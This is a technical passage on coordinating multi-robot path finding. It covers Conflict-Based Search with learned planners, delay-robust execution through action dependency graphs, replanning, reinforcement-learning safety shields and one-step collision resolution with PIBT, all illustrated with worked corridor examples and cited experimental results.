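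Stopping every robot when the search returns no plan can cause a collision, because robots need room to brake. Suppose two robots drive one behind the other at 1.5 metres per second. The leader can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so it stops within 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 metres. The follower carries a heavy load and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 1.125 metres. It hits the leader if the gap is less than 0.75 metres. The original plan may have passed the check with a much smaller gap, because it kept both robots moving.

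The robots can avoid this by slowing down in proportion, as if a single clock for the whole plan were slowing to a stop. The fleet then passes only through arrangements that occur in the checked plan. The robot with the weakest brakes determines the stopping time, so both robots in the example would take 1.5 seconds to stop. This method requires good communication and robots that can follow their paths at any lower speed. It does not work for aircraft, which instead need a holding pattern that the coordinator keeps clear of other traffic.

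Robots that stop in corridors and doorways may leave the coordinator with a harder problem than the one it failed to solve. Repeating the same request helps only if something changes. With deterministic planners, CBS will fail in the same way unless it has more time, but a diffusion model starts from new noise and may find a path on the second attempt. The coordinator can also make the problem smaller by moving only a few robots and treating the rest as agents whose only path is to stay parked. This can get traffic moving again if none of the parked robots blocks the only way through.

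## Keeping the plan safe while it is carried out

CBS approves one fixed path for each robot. A learned policy chooses each movement from its current inputs, so if it keeps running after planning, it may take the robot off the approved path.

A robot that runs its learned policy again on the floor may not follow the path that CBS approved. The reinforcement-learning policy of Veerapaneni and colleagues did not take constraints as an input, so during planning a surrounding program masked every movement that would break one. (They also trained a version that did take constraints, but it performed worse.) The program also backtracked at dead ends, which a moving robot can only do by driving back. A robot running the policy without this program might choose a movement that the program had masked. Its distance sensors might also detect other robots, which were absent when the policy produced its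 path. A diffusion model would probably give a different path if it were called a second time.

A robot can use an approved path in three ways. It can replay the path, reaching each point exactly at the planned time. It can track the path with a controller, a program that measures the robot's position and corrects its speed and steering. Or it can let the policy act freely and treat the approved path as a forecast.

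CBS guarantees that robots won't collide if they follow its plan exactly. If a controller tracks the plan imperfectly, the guarantee holds only if the plan leaves enough room for the controller's errors. For example, if two disk-shaped robots each stay within 0.05 metres of their planned positions at every moment, they can come at most 0.1 metres closer than planned, so they remain safe if the plan keeps their edges more than 0.1 metres apart. The guarantee does not cover a policy that acts freely, because CBS never checked the movements the policy will choose. Such a policy needs a shield that corrects its actions as it chooses them.

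### How a short delay causes a collision

A robot can follow its path exactly and still be late. In the left child node of the earlier example, mouse 1 waits at A1 while mouse 2 passes through D. Suppose mouse 2 stalls at B1 for one step and both mice otherwise keep to their plans.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse 1, on time | A1 | A1 | D |
| Mouse 2, as planned | B1 | D | G2 |
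| Mouse 2, one step late | B1 | B1 | D |

Both mice are now at D at step 3, although CBS approved a valid plan and neither mouse left its route.

Letting agents pass in whatever order they arrive can cause a different failure. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose goal lies on another agent's only route. The second agent should pass before the first one parks. If the second is one step late and the first parks before it passes, the second can never reach its goal.

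Delays are common when plans are tight. *The Cost of Executability* (Roselli, Combrink and Zhang, 2026) used AOC-CBS to plan for 21 to 40 simulated robots. Each robot had a controller that tracked its path and tried to avoid the other robots. The planner assumed constant speed and instant turns, but the robots had to slow down for corners. They could catch up by driving up to 50 percent faster than planned.

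Robots that used conventional planners often failed to carry out their collision-free plans. A run succeeded if every robot reached its goal without colliding or falling more than 30 seconds behind schedule. On an open map, 50 to 55 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 20 to 23 percent in a maze. Collisions ended 3.9 percent of runs on the open map and 7.7 percent in the maze, and most other failures were due to lateness. Such failures in execution are therefore not specific to learned policies.

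One remedy is to leave a gap in time between robots that use the same place. If mouse 1 waited two steps at A1 instead of one, the mice would take 8 steps in total instead of 7, but they would not collide if mouse 2 were delayed by one step at any point. Researchers call a plan *k*-robust if it stays free of collisions when any number of agents are up to *k* steps late.

In the tests by Roselli and colleagues, a margin of 2 time units raised the success rate to 78 percent on the open map and 41 percent in the maze, and increased plan cost by only 4 to 6 percent. A margin of 10 units in the maze increased plan cost by 37 to 57 percent. Large margins also made planning harder. On one version of the maze, AOC-CBS solved 92 percent of the problems with a margin of 10, but only 3 of the 13 hard cases tested with a margin of 30.

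Planning for larger robots added less cost but helped less. It widens the gaps between robots but does not help a late robot catch up with its schedule. Doubling the assumed radius raised the cost by at most 1.6 percent and made a significant difference in only 6 of 72 comparisons, one of them for the worse.

### Waiting for the robot ahead

A margin protects only against delays shorter than itself. An action dependency graph removes this limit by keeping the planned order of the robots and giving up the planned times. Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, build the graph from a finished plan:

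1. Each action, such as moving from one cell to the next, becomes a node.
2. A link joins each robot's actions in sequence.
3. If two robots use the same cell, another link runs from the action with which the earlier robot leaves it to the action with which the later robot enters it.

During execution, a central program releases each action only after other robots have finished the actions it depends on. Each robot reports when it completes an action.

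In the mouse example, the only link between the two robots is that mouse 1's move into D must wait for mouse 2's move out of D. If mouse 2 stalls for an hour, mouse 1 waits for an hour. Even if neither robot is late, mouse 1 enters D one step later than planned, because it cannot set off until mouse 2 has reached G2.

*Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (Dunkel, 2024) shows that planned waits can be left out, since the links already make a robot wait when it has to. Each action also needs at most one link from another robot, the last to leave the cell beforehand, because other links already enforce the order of earlier robots. With these changes, the time to build the graph grows only slightly faster than the number of actions.

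Hönig and colleagues tested the graph in a simulated warehouse with 50 robots. No robots collided, and the picking stations were in use 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when all robots waited for each other after every step. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* argues that the graph is as robust as a method widely used in industry, in which robots plan separately and reserve space in a shared table.

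### Why finite delays cause neither collision nor deadlock

*A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues, 2020) proves that robots that follow the graph reach their goals without colliding. The proof requires that the graph has no cycle, meaning a chain of links from an action back to itself, and that there is a finite number of delays, each of which ends.

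The proof of safety is by induction. Every robot starts in its own cell. Suppose no two robots have shared a cell so far, and one is about to enter cell *v*. It had to wait for every robot that uses *v* earlier in the plan to finish leaving, and any robot that uses *v* later is still waiting for its turn. The cell is therefore empty, and the same reasoning applies to the next move.

Every action eventually finishes because the graph is finite and has no cycle. Following the links back from any unfinished action to the unfinished actions it is waiting for must end at one that is waiting for nothing, so some robot can always act. That robot's delay eventually ends, and the number of unfinished actions falls by one. This repeats until none are left.

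The argument relies on conditions that Hönig and colleagues state for their robots. A robot must stay close to its path, be able to wait between actions, eventually finish every action and report completion promptly. A late report only makes other robots wait, but a premature one could cause a collision.

Each cell must be large enough to hold a robot. On maps where neighbouring positions are closer together, Berndt and colleagues combine several short moves into one action, so that a robot no longer overlaps its starting position when it finishes the action.

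A path from a diffusion model has no cells, so to use the graph, the coordinator would have to divide the path into stretches that end where the robot can wait, treat two robots' overlapping stretches like a shared cell, and check the result for cycles.

### Circular moves and close following

Some valid CBS plans produce a cycle in the dependency graph. This happens, for example, when four robots occupy a two-by-two block and each moves clockwise into the next robot's cell. In the plan, they move at the same instant and never collide. Under the graph, each robot waits for the one ahead to leave, so none of them ever moves.

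Hönig and colleagues prevent this by adding a rule to CBS that forbids a robot to leave a cell at right angles to another robot entering it. A 1-robust plan, in which no robot enters a cell that another occupied one step earlier, also rules out cycles. *CREST* (2026) explains that every link in such a plan leads from an earlier step to a later one. A chain of links therefore cannot return to its start. The rule has to be part of planning, and Dunkel found cycles in some ready-made plans from a public benchmark.

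A column of robots driving in a straight line causes no cycle, but each robot has to wait until the one ahead has cleared its cell, so the column spreads out. Su, Veerapaneni and Li (2024), in *Bidirectional Temporal Plan Graph*, avoid this by letting a robot enter a cell while the one ahead is leaving, which also lets rings of three or more robots rotate. The researchers assume every robot has sensors that stop it automatically if the one ahead stops. The resulting plans are shorter, but safety depends on those sensors and the brakes as well as on the order in which robots visit each cell.

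### Choosing a better order

The graph prevents collisions however long a delay lasts, but one slow robot can hold up many others. Planners can reduce this by accounting for likely delays. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities* (Ma, Kumar and Koenig, 2017) assumes that each move an agent attempts fails with probability *p*, so a move takes 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average. That is two steps for an agent that fails half the time and about 1.1 for one that fails a tenth of the time. A version of CBS uses these averages to look for a plan that finishes early.

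During execution, each agent counts the messages it has received from the others to decide whether it may move. This rule keeps the agents in order however long the delays last, so if the estimated delay probabilities are wrong, the plan may take longer than expected, but the agents still do not collide.

The order can also change during execution. If mouse 2 is stuck at B1, mouse 1 could go first. Berndt and colleagues pair each link between robots with a reverse link, which here makes mouse 2 wait until mouse 1 has left D. An optimisation program repeatedly chooses one direction for each pair to reduce the expected travel time, and accepts only combinations without a cycle.

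Su and colleagues do this work before the robots set off. Their method uses a temporal plan graph, which records the same kind of order, but its nodes are the robots' positions instead of their actions. An algorithm finds the crossings where either order is safe, and the robots then pass these first come, first served. This removed 8 to 20 percent of unnecessary waiting. It never made a plan slower in 3,900 simulations, although the researchers constructed an example where it would.

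Reordering does not help if a late robot needs a different route. In *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025) use the graph to decide when to look for new paths. Whenever a robot finishes an action, their program updates the expected times of all the actions that depend on it. The program then calculates how long each robot will have to wait for others, and replans if any robot's wait is more than 2 seconds longer than in the original plan.

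In 1,300 simulated tests, an intruder blocked a robot for several seconds. The program replanned in about a third of them and recovered about 27 percent of the time lost in those cases. Replanning at a random moment recovered 7 percent.

Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, trained a neural network to make this decision. In the test cases, it achieved 94.6 percent of the possible savings from replanning. Those possible savings were modest, because replanning helped in only about 7 percent of cases and recovered an average of 29 percent of the added travel time in those. The network's mistakes cannot cause a collision, because the graph still controls the robots' movements. Its worst unnecessary replan lost 2 seconds.

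### What the graph does not cover

The graph depends on reports of finished actions, which may not show where a robot is. In a seven-robot demonstration by Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, the server had no data on the robots' positions, and the robots could not detect one another. If a wheel slips and a robot slides into the next lane, such a server has no information that would make it hold back the robot coming along that lane.

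Planners can allow for errors in robots' positions if they have a model of those errors. *Chance-Constrained Multi-Robot Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainties* (Theurkauf, Kottinger and colleagues, 2023) combines CBS with a planner that tracks how uncertain each robot's position becomes. This limits the probability of a collision, but the limit holds only if the errors follow the assumed Gaussian distribution. A patch of oil on the floor, for example, may cause much larger errors than the model allows.

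A robot that breaks down and never restarts violates the assumption that delays end. Robots that have to pass after it stay safe but wait forever. *Fault-Tolerant Offline Multi-Agent Path Planning* (Okumura and Tixeuil, 2022) prepares backup paths that a robot takes when it detects a broken-down neighbour. Robots further away may not know about the breakdown, so their paths have to be safe whether or not the neighbouring robot switches to its backup.

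Finding such a set of paths is NP-hard. No such set exists if a robot can reach its goal only by passing through another robot's goal, because the other robot might break down there. The method assumes that robots always recognise a broken-down neighbour correctly.

A lost message has a similar effect to a breakdown. If mouse 2's report that it has left D never arrives, mouse 1 waits at A1 unnecessarily. Sending the report again solves this, but if agents count messages, as in the method of Ma and colleagues, each message needs a label, because an agent that counted the same message twice could move too early.

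People and unregistered machines do not appear in the graph, so robots have to detect them with their own sensors. In the system of Hönig and colleagues, a robot that detects an unexpected obstacle stops, discards its remaining instructions and notifies the planner. The graph then holds back the robots that were due to follow that robot. The graph does not protect the person or machine from a robot that fails to detect them or cannot brake in time.

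### Replanning while the robots move

To replan, the coordinator gives CBS the robots' current positions as new starting points. These positions go out of date during the search. In the 50-robot simulation, replanning took 15 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 15 metres in that time, so a plan that starts from its old position is useless.

Hönig and colleagues plan from positions that the robots will reach later, so the robots can keep moving while the new plan is computed. Stopping them all would also avoid the problem, but it would waste time. For each robot, they choose a last action under the old plan, far enough ahead to cover the expected planning time. Then they follow the links backwards and add every action that these last actions depend on. For instance, if robot 2 must clear a cell before robot 3 can take its last action, robot 2 also has to complete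 that move under the old plan.

CBS plans from the positions where these committed actions end. When the coordinator adds the new plan to the graph, new actions may have to wait for old ones, but never the reverse. The robots can therefore switch plans at different times without colliding. In the simulation, no robot ran out of instructions while waiting for a new plan.

The longer planning takes, the further ahead the robots have to commit. Veerapaneni and colleagues did not test replanning during execution because their planners were too slow to call often. Their searches could last two minutes, so if a corridor became blocked, robots might have to follow an old plan for that long, and any robot that reached the blockage would have to stop and wait. By contrast, planning time was negligible in the experiments of Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues, who used a conventional planner for up to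 25 robots on small maps.

Some replanning can be done before anything goes wrong. *Precomputing Multi-Agent Path Replanning Using Temporal Flexibility* (2026) describes a method that calculates in advance an agent's best path for every possible departure time, given the other agents' plans. A late agent can then look up a new path immediately, and no other agent has to change course. If no such path exists, the coordinator has to run a full search.

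## Shields for reinforcement learning, and how they differ from Conflict-Based Search

Shields protect robots that run their learned policies freely on the floor. They come from formal methods, a field of computer science that proves properties of programs and controllers. Their original purpose in reinforcement learning was to keep an agent safe even in its first attempts, when its actions are still close to random.

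### From a safety rule to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, described the construction that most later work follows:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level > 0) requires that a water tank never runs dry. The rule must be a safety property, so every violation has to show up after finitely many steps.
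2. The designer supplies a coarse model of the environment. It covers only the facts that matter for the rule, and it includes everything that could happen after each action.
3. A program combines the rule and the model into a game between two players. At each turn, the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.
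4. The program calculates the winning region *W*, the set of states from which the system can avoid losing forever. It starts with all the safe states, removes each one from which the environment can force the game out of the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out.

The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in the winning region. In state *g*, after observation *l*, these are

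{*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*},

where δ gives the next state.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre tank that must never fill up or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the tank would not be full after one second, but the valve would have to stay open for three, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank.

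The proof of safety is a short induction. The game starts in *W*, every allowed action keeps it in *W*, and *W* contains no unsafe state. Every state in *W* also has at least one allowed action, so the game can always continue. The argument does not depend on how the learner chooses actions, so the learner can be a black box, like the planners under CBS.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. A coarser model fits more environments, so the shield blocks more actions. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies.

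A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A pre-emptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so it also works with an already trained policy. Designers can penalize the learner during training each time the shield replaces an action, but the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay active after training.

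### Two agents in a corridor

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to several agents. Its example is a corridor of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 10 points for reaching an end of the corridor and loses 1 for a collision.

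The model tracks only the distance *d* between the agents, which is −1 when the blue agent is immediately to the left of the orange one. With the blue agent's action first in each pair, the safety rule forbids three things:

- *d* = 0, which means that both agents are in the same cell
- the joint actions (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay) when *d* = −1
- the mirror images of these joint actions when *d* = 1

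Suppose the blue agent chooses to stay and the orange agent chooses to move left. Both would end up in cell 3, so the shield replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay) and gives the orange agent a 1-point penalty. The orange agent can then learn to avoid the move without colliding.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues add a second requirement to minimal interference. When a joint action is unsafe, the shield must change as few agents' actions as possible, which is why the blue agent's action stays the same.

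A centralized shield is a single shield that monitors the joint actions of all agents. The computation needed to build one grows exponentially with the number of agents, for the same reason as in joint search. On their grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a centralized shield for more than two agents.

Factored shields reduce this work by dividing up the space. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. An agent that crosses the border leaves one shield and joins the other, and it can cross only if both shields allow it. Otherwise it stays where it is.

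### The results of 2021

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested whether penalties alone could prevent collisions. They raised the penalty step by step for independent learners, which treat the other agents as part of the environment, but some collisions remained. On two of the four maps, the agents also learned to stay away from each other instead of reaching their goals, because this led to a smaller penalty.

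They then used a learning method in which two agents take account of each other only where necessary. In tests after training, these agents averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions without a shield and none with a centralized or factored shield. The centralized shield also shortened the agents' routes on three of the four maps. Routes were slightly longer with factored shields than with the centralized one on every map, because agents lost time at the borders.

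The best-known results come from two tasks with four agents, too many for a centralized shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. Agents with factored shields never collided, but in the second task they earned lower rewards than the unshielded agents.

### Shields for larger teams

In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) describe agents that get stuck at the border between two shields because neither shield has information about the other side. Their method starts with one shield per agent, merges shields when agents come close and splits them again when agents move apart. With a known model of the agents' movement, teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions in tests. With a learned model, the safety rate was lower but still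 above 90 percent, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model can weaken the safety guarantee.

Dynamic shields look only *k* steps ahead to save computation. Xiao and colleagues present a proof that every action is still safe, but Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that looking *k* steps ahead does not guarantee safety indefinitely. A simple example supports their objection. Suppose a cart at its top speed of 3 metres per second needs 9 metres to stop, and its shield looks 2 seconds ahead. If an obstacle is 10 metres away, the shield allows full speed because the cart can cover only 6 metres in 2 seconds. A second later the obstacle is 7 metres away, and the cart can no longer stop in time. A limited look-ahead is enough only if it covers the time needed to reach a state that the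 agent can safely maintain.

Brorholt and colleagues give each agent its own shield, which looks ahead without limit and needs no communication while the agents are moving. Their example is a line of ten cars in which the front car moves unpredictably and the other nine have shields. Every gap between cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. At first, no shield could guarantee this for a car in the middle, because the car behind could hit it. The damage would stop it, and it could no longer control the gap ahead.

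The solution is to build the shields in order, starting with the rear car. It has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee the gap in front without any assumptions. The next car's shield can then assume that the rear car will not hit it, and so on up the line. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the whole line is safe if each shield relies only on guarantees from shields built before it and the combined shields always leave the agents an allowed action. The order prevents circular reasoning, in which two agents would each be safe only if the other was.

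Building separate shields was much faster than building a centralized one. For a line of three cars, the researchers stopped building a centralized shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, a centralized shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200-metre maximum, one shield took 6.5 seconds to build, and all nine cars could use copies of it. The designer still has to find suitable rules for the individual agents, a task that Brorholt and colleagues call an art.

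### Contracts between agents

Some tasks do not fit such an order because agents have to rely on each other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent's shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent chooses, it can permit only 0, so the agents lose the safe pair (1, 0) even if it earns the highest reward. If agent 2 is obliged to always choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

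Adalat and colleagues call a set of such obligations, one per agent, a contract. In one of their test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to the goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. Without a contract, the runner's shield has to allow for the others stepping off their plates at any moment, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. A contract obliges the two agents to stay on their plates until someone reaches the goal, so the shield can let the runner through.

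Before training, a program checks that the obligations in a contract together imply the overall safety rule. It also checks that every agent can be given a list of allowed actions at each step so that any combination of choices from these lists is safe. Adalat and colleagues prove that the agents then satisfy the overall rule even if their obligations depend on each other in a circle. At run time, the agents don't need to communicate, as long as each can work out its own list from what it observes.

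They also prove that if the program has approved a contract that permits the best safe policy, agents limited to approved contracts can do as well as that policy. The theorem does not ensure that the search will find such a contract or that training will find the policy. In the largest test cases, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts and approved up to 390. For the rules chosen in three of the six tasks, no set of separate shields existed without contracts. However, the check covers the joint states of all agents, so the work done in advance still grows quickly with the size of the team.

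### Limited vision and uncertain movement

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, built shields for agents that see only their surroundings and cannot communicate. Each shield tracks every situation the team could be in, given what its own agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Even blind agents can use such shields in some cases, if the designer specifies a safe sequence of joint positions and each shield tracks the current step.

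The tests used small grids and agents that chose at random among their allowed actions. Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious shield with a permissive one, which distinguishes more situations and so allows more actions. The table shows results on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles. "Shield failure" means the shield could not identify any action as safe.

| Agents | Range of vision | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reached their goals |
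|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not applicable | none | 72.7% | none | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | blind | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield prevented every collision, mostly by making agents stay where they were, and few reached their destinations. The permissive shield did much better when agents could see far enough, but with less information it often had no safe action to offer. Designers can find this out in advance by using a model-checking program to calculate upper and lower limits on the probability of failure for any policy. These tests counted a collision only when two agents were in the same cell, so agents could swap places, which CBS treats as a conflict.

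When robots sometimes slip, every action may carry some risk, and a shield can only limit it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that calculates each action's risk, meaning the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows actions up to a chosen risk, such as 5 percent. If every action exceeds the limit, it still allows the least risky ones, even though they may be unsafe. The library can also treat other agents as opponents and calculate the risk assuming they do the worst they can.

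Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes twenty independent 5 percent risks has a 64 percent chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee a limit on the overall probability of a violation, and develops shields that do.

The probabilities are also usually unknown. If a robot does not slip in 100 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its slip probability still extends to 3.6 percent. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield that assumes the worst probabilities within such intervals. It also keeps a budget for the total probability of a violation and allows only choices that stay within it. They prove that, at a confidence level the designer sets,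 every policy under the shield keeps the total risk below the chosen limit. With too few trials, the intervals can be so wide that no shield exists. The method covers a single agent, and the researchers plan to extend it to games with several players.

### The two methods side by side

The table compares CBS with a shield built from a safety game, the kind of shield with the strongest guarantee. Some later shields give up part of that guarantee for speed. For instance, those based on PIBT, a fast rule-based method for coordinating agents, resolve conflicts only for the next step.

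| | Shield from a safety game | CBS with learned planners |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked | The agents' next joint action | A complete path for every agent |
| When | At every step of the journey | Before the journey |
| How far ahead | Without limit | To the end of the plan, when all agents are parked |
| Model needed | How actions can change the facts that matter for safety | Each agent's space-time volume, but not how the agent moves |
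| Safety during training | Yes, if the shield is active | No, because the planners train beforehand |
| Whether a safe answer always exists | Yes, from any state in the winning region | No, because the search can fail or run forever |
| Progress to goals | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed if the search returns a plan and the agents follow it |
| Range of safety rules | Any temporal-logic safety rule that the model can express | Collisions between agents, in the form described so far |
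| Cost as agents increase | Exponential for a centralized shield, mostly before use | Exponential in the worst case, for each planning request |

A shield's designer has to know what each action might do to the robot, including how far it may slide or how long it takes to stop. CBS needs no such central model, which is why Veerapaneni and colleagues could use it for robots with very different dynamics.

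The methods also handle delays differently. A CBS plan needs something like an action dependency graph to stay safe if a robot stalls. In a safety game, the designer can model stalling as a possible event. The shield then stops a robot from entering a cell until the robot ahead has left it. This needs no further mechanism, but it spreads out a column of robots, as the graph does.

A shield can allow for people in the same way, using a model that includes every step a person might take. The winning region then contains only states in which the robots can stay safe whatever the person does. CBS would need a single path for the person in advance. In a narrow corridor, however, the shield cannot rule out contact if the person may walk into a stationary robot.

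Shields can also enforce rules about sequences of events, such as keeping a valve open for three seconds or a way back open for the runner. CBS needs a way to turn each violation into separate constraints on single agents.

### A corridor with one passing bay

A small example shows the difference in progress. The six-cell corridor now has a passing bay next to cell 3, with room for one robot. Robot A starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 6, and robot B starts in cell 6 and has to reach cell 1. Each uses a policy that was trained alone and always drives towards its goal.

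With a shield, the robots meet after two steps, with A in cell 3 and B in cell 4. A's policy selects right and B's selects left, which would make them swap places, so the shield has to replace (right, left). Sending A into the bay while B moves left would be safe and would let them pass. But (stay, stay) is also safe, and the safety rule doesn't rank one above the other. If the shield selects (stay, stay), the robots don't move, their policies select the same actions again, and they never pass each other.

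The rule about changing as few actions as possible does not solve this. It excludes (stay, stay), which changes both robots' actions, but it allows (left, left), which changes only A's. Repeating (left, left) moves the robots left until A is in cell 1 and B is in cell 2. A can't move any further left, so the only safe replacement that changes one action is (right, right), which moves the robots to cells 2 and 3. If the shield chooses (left, left) each time they get there, the robots move back and forth forever, in a livelock instead of a deadlock.

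Policies that train with the shield active might learn to use the bay, because reaching their goals increases their reward. Random choices can also break a deadlock, which may have helped the agents in Yang and Yoshida's tests. However, neither guarantees that both robots will arrive.

CBS looks at the whole journey. In the root node, each robot drives straight ahead, for a total cost of 10, and they swap places between steps 2 and 3. Plans in which a robot only waits just move the conflict. One of the robots has to enter the bay, which adds at least two steps, so the best plan costs 12:

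| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 2 | 3 | bay | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Robot B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CBS returns nothing until it finds such a plan, so the robots need a fallback, such as staying parked at their ends of the corridor. The search must first go through the nodes of cost 10 and 11, none of which contains a valid plan. In a longer corridor this can take a long time, because the constraint tree grows exponentially with the corridor's length, as Li and colleagues found for ordinary CBS.

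CBS also needs a planner that can return a path through the bay. A policy that only drives forward would not produce one by itself. A surrounding program like Veerapaneni and colleagues' could help, but it does not ensure that the planner finds the bay.

Without the bay, the shield still keeps the robots safe for as long as they stand there, while ordinary CBS searches forever. The same can happen if the map has a bay but it is too small for the robots. Walker and Sturtevant show a problem that is solvable only if the agents' width is ignored.

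A shield could guarantee progress here if the rule included a deadline, such as "both robots arrive within 20 steps". This is a safety property, because any violation is evident by step 20. The winning region would then contain only states from which both robots can still arrive in time, and the shield would send one of them into the bay when that was the only choice left. For two robots in seven cells, the game has about 42 × 20 = 840 states. With many robots, solving the game becomes as hard as the joint search that CBS is designed to avoid.

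### Does CBS count as a shield?

Brorholt and colleagues define a shield as a strategy that gives at least one allowed action in every state and keeps the system safe from every state in the winning region. CBS is not strictly a shield, because it returns one plan for one starting arrangement, and sometimes no plan at all. If a robot leaves its path, the plan has no instruction for the new situation. CBS also does not check actions as the policy chooses them.

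CBS comes closer to being a shield if "action" is defined more broadly to include a complete set of paths. The planners propose paths, and CBS returns them unchanged if they contain no conflict, so it interferes only when necessary. If there is a conflict, it looks for replacements, as a post-posed shield does. However, ordinary CBS minimises total cost, not the number of robots whose paths change.

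When the CBS search fails, a fallback can supply the missing plan. Brorholt and colleagues describe an established method that uses a fallback, called model-predictive shielding. A program simulates the learned policy's next step and carries it out only if a backup policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. For CBS, the last valid plan can serve as the backup if it ends with every robot safely parked. Both methods assume that the robots move as predicted.

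CBS with such a fallback therefore qualifies as a shield under the broader definition, while CBS alone does not.

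## Shields that resolve only the next step

Learned path-finding policies that choose one move at a time usually run with a one-step collision shield, which turns the agents' proposed moves into a collision-free joint move. The shield needs no advance computation, unlike one built from a safety game. But it only resolves collisions in the next step, so it cannot ensure that the agents reach their goals.

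### Freezing the agents that would collide

The simplest shield makes agents wait if their moves would collide. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this CS-Naive in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*. A program simulates the proposed moves and replaces every colliding move with a wait. It repeats this until no collisions remain, because a waiting agent may block the one behind it.

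Suppose a corridor one cell wide opens into a room, and its last three cells are numbered 1, 2 and 3, with cell 3 next to the room. Agent A, in cell 1, is heading right, toward the room, and agent B, in cell 2, is heading left along the corridor. Agent C has stopped at its goal in cell 3. A and B propose to swap places, so the shield freezes both. If their policies always choose the most probable action, A and B propose the same moves at the next step and are deadlocked. Any agent that comes up behind A has to stop too.

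A typical policy gives a probability for each of the five actions, but CS-Naive uses only the chosen action, so it never tries an agent's second choice.

### Priority inheritance with backtracking

*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) introduced PIBT, which considers alternative moves for each agent. Each agent has a priority and a ranked list of moves, normally ordered by the remaining distance to the goal. PIBT goes through the agents in order of priority and reserves a cell for each. If another agent is in that cell and has not yet planned, that agent inherits the higher priority and must plan immediately.

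In the corridor, suppose A has the highest priority:

1. A's first choice is cell 2, so the program reserves it. B is there, so B inherits A's priority and plans next.
2. B's first choice is cell 1, but this would be a swap with A. B cannot stay in cell 2 either, because A has reserved it. The program reserves cell 3 for B, and C inherits the priority.
3. C would rather stay at its goal, but B has reserved cell 3 and A has reserved cell 2. C takes cell 4, which is free.
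4. Every agent now has a cell, and all three move one cell to the right.

Two more steps like this bring A into the room, where the agents have space to pass each other.

Backtracking is necessary when the chain of agents has nowhere to go. If a wall closed off cell 4, C would have no cell to move to and would report failure to B. B, with no other option, would report failure to A. A would then give up cell 2 and try its next choice. If A's next choice is to wait, all three agents wait.

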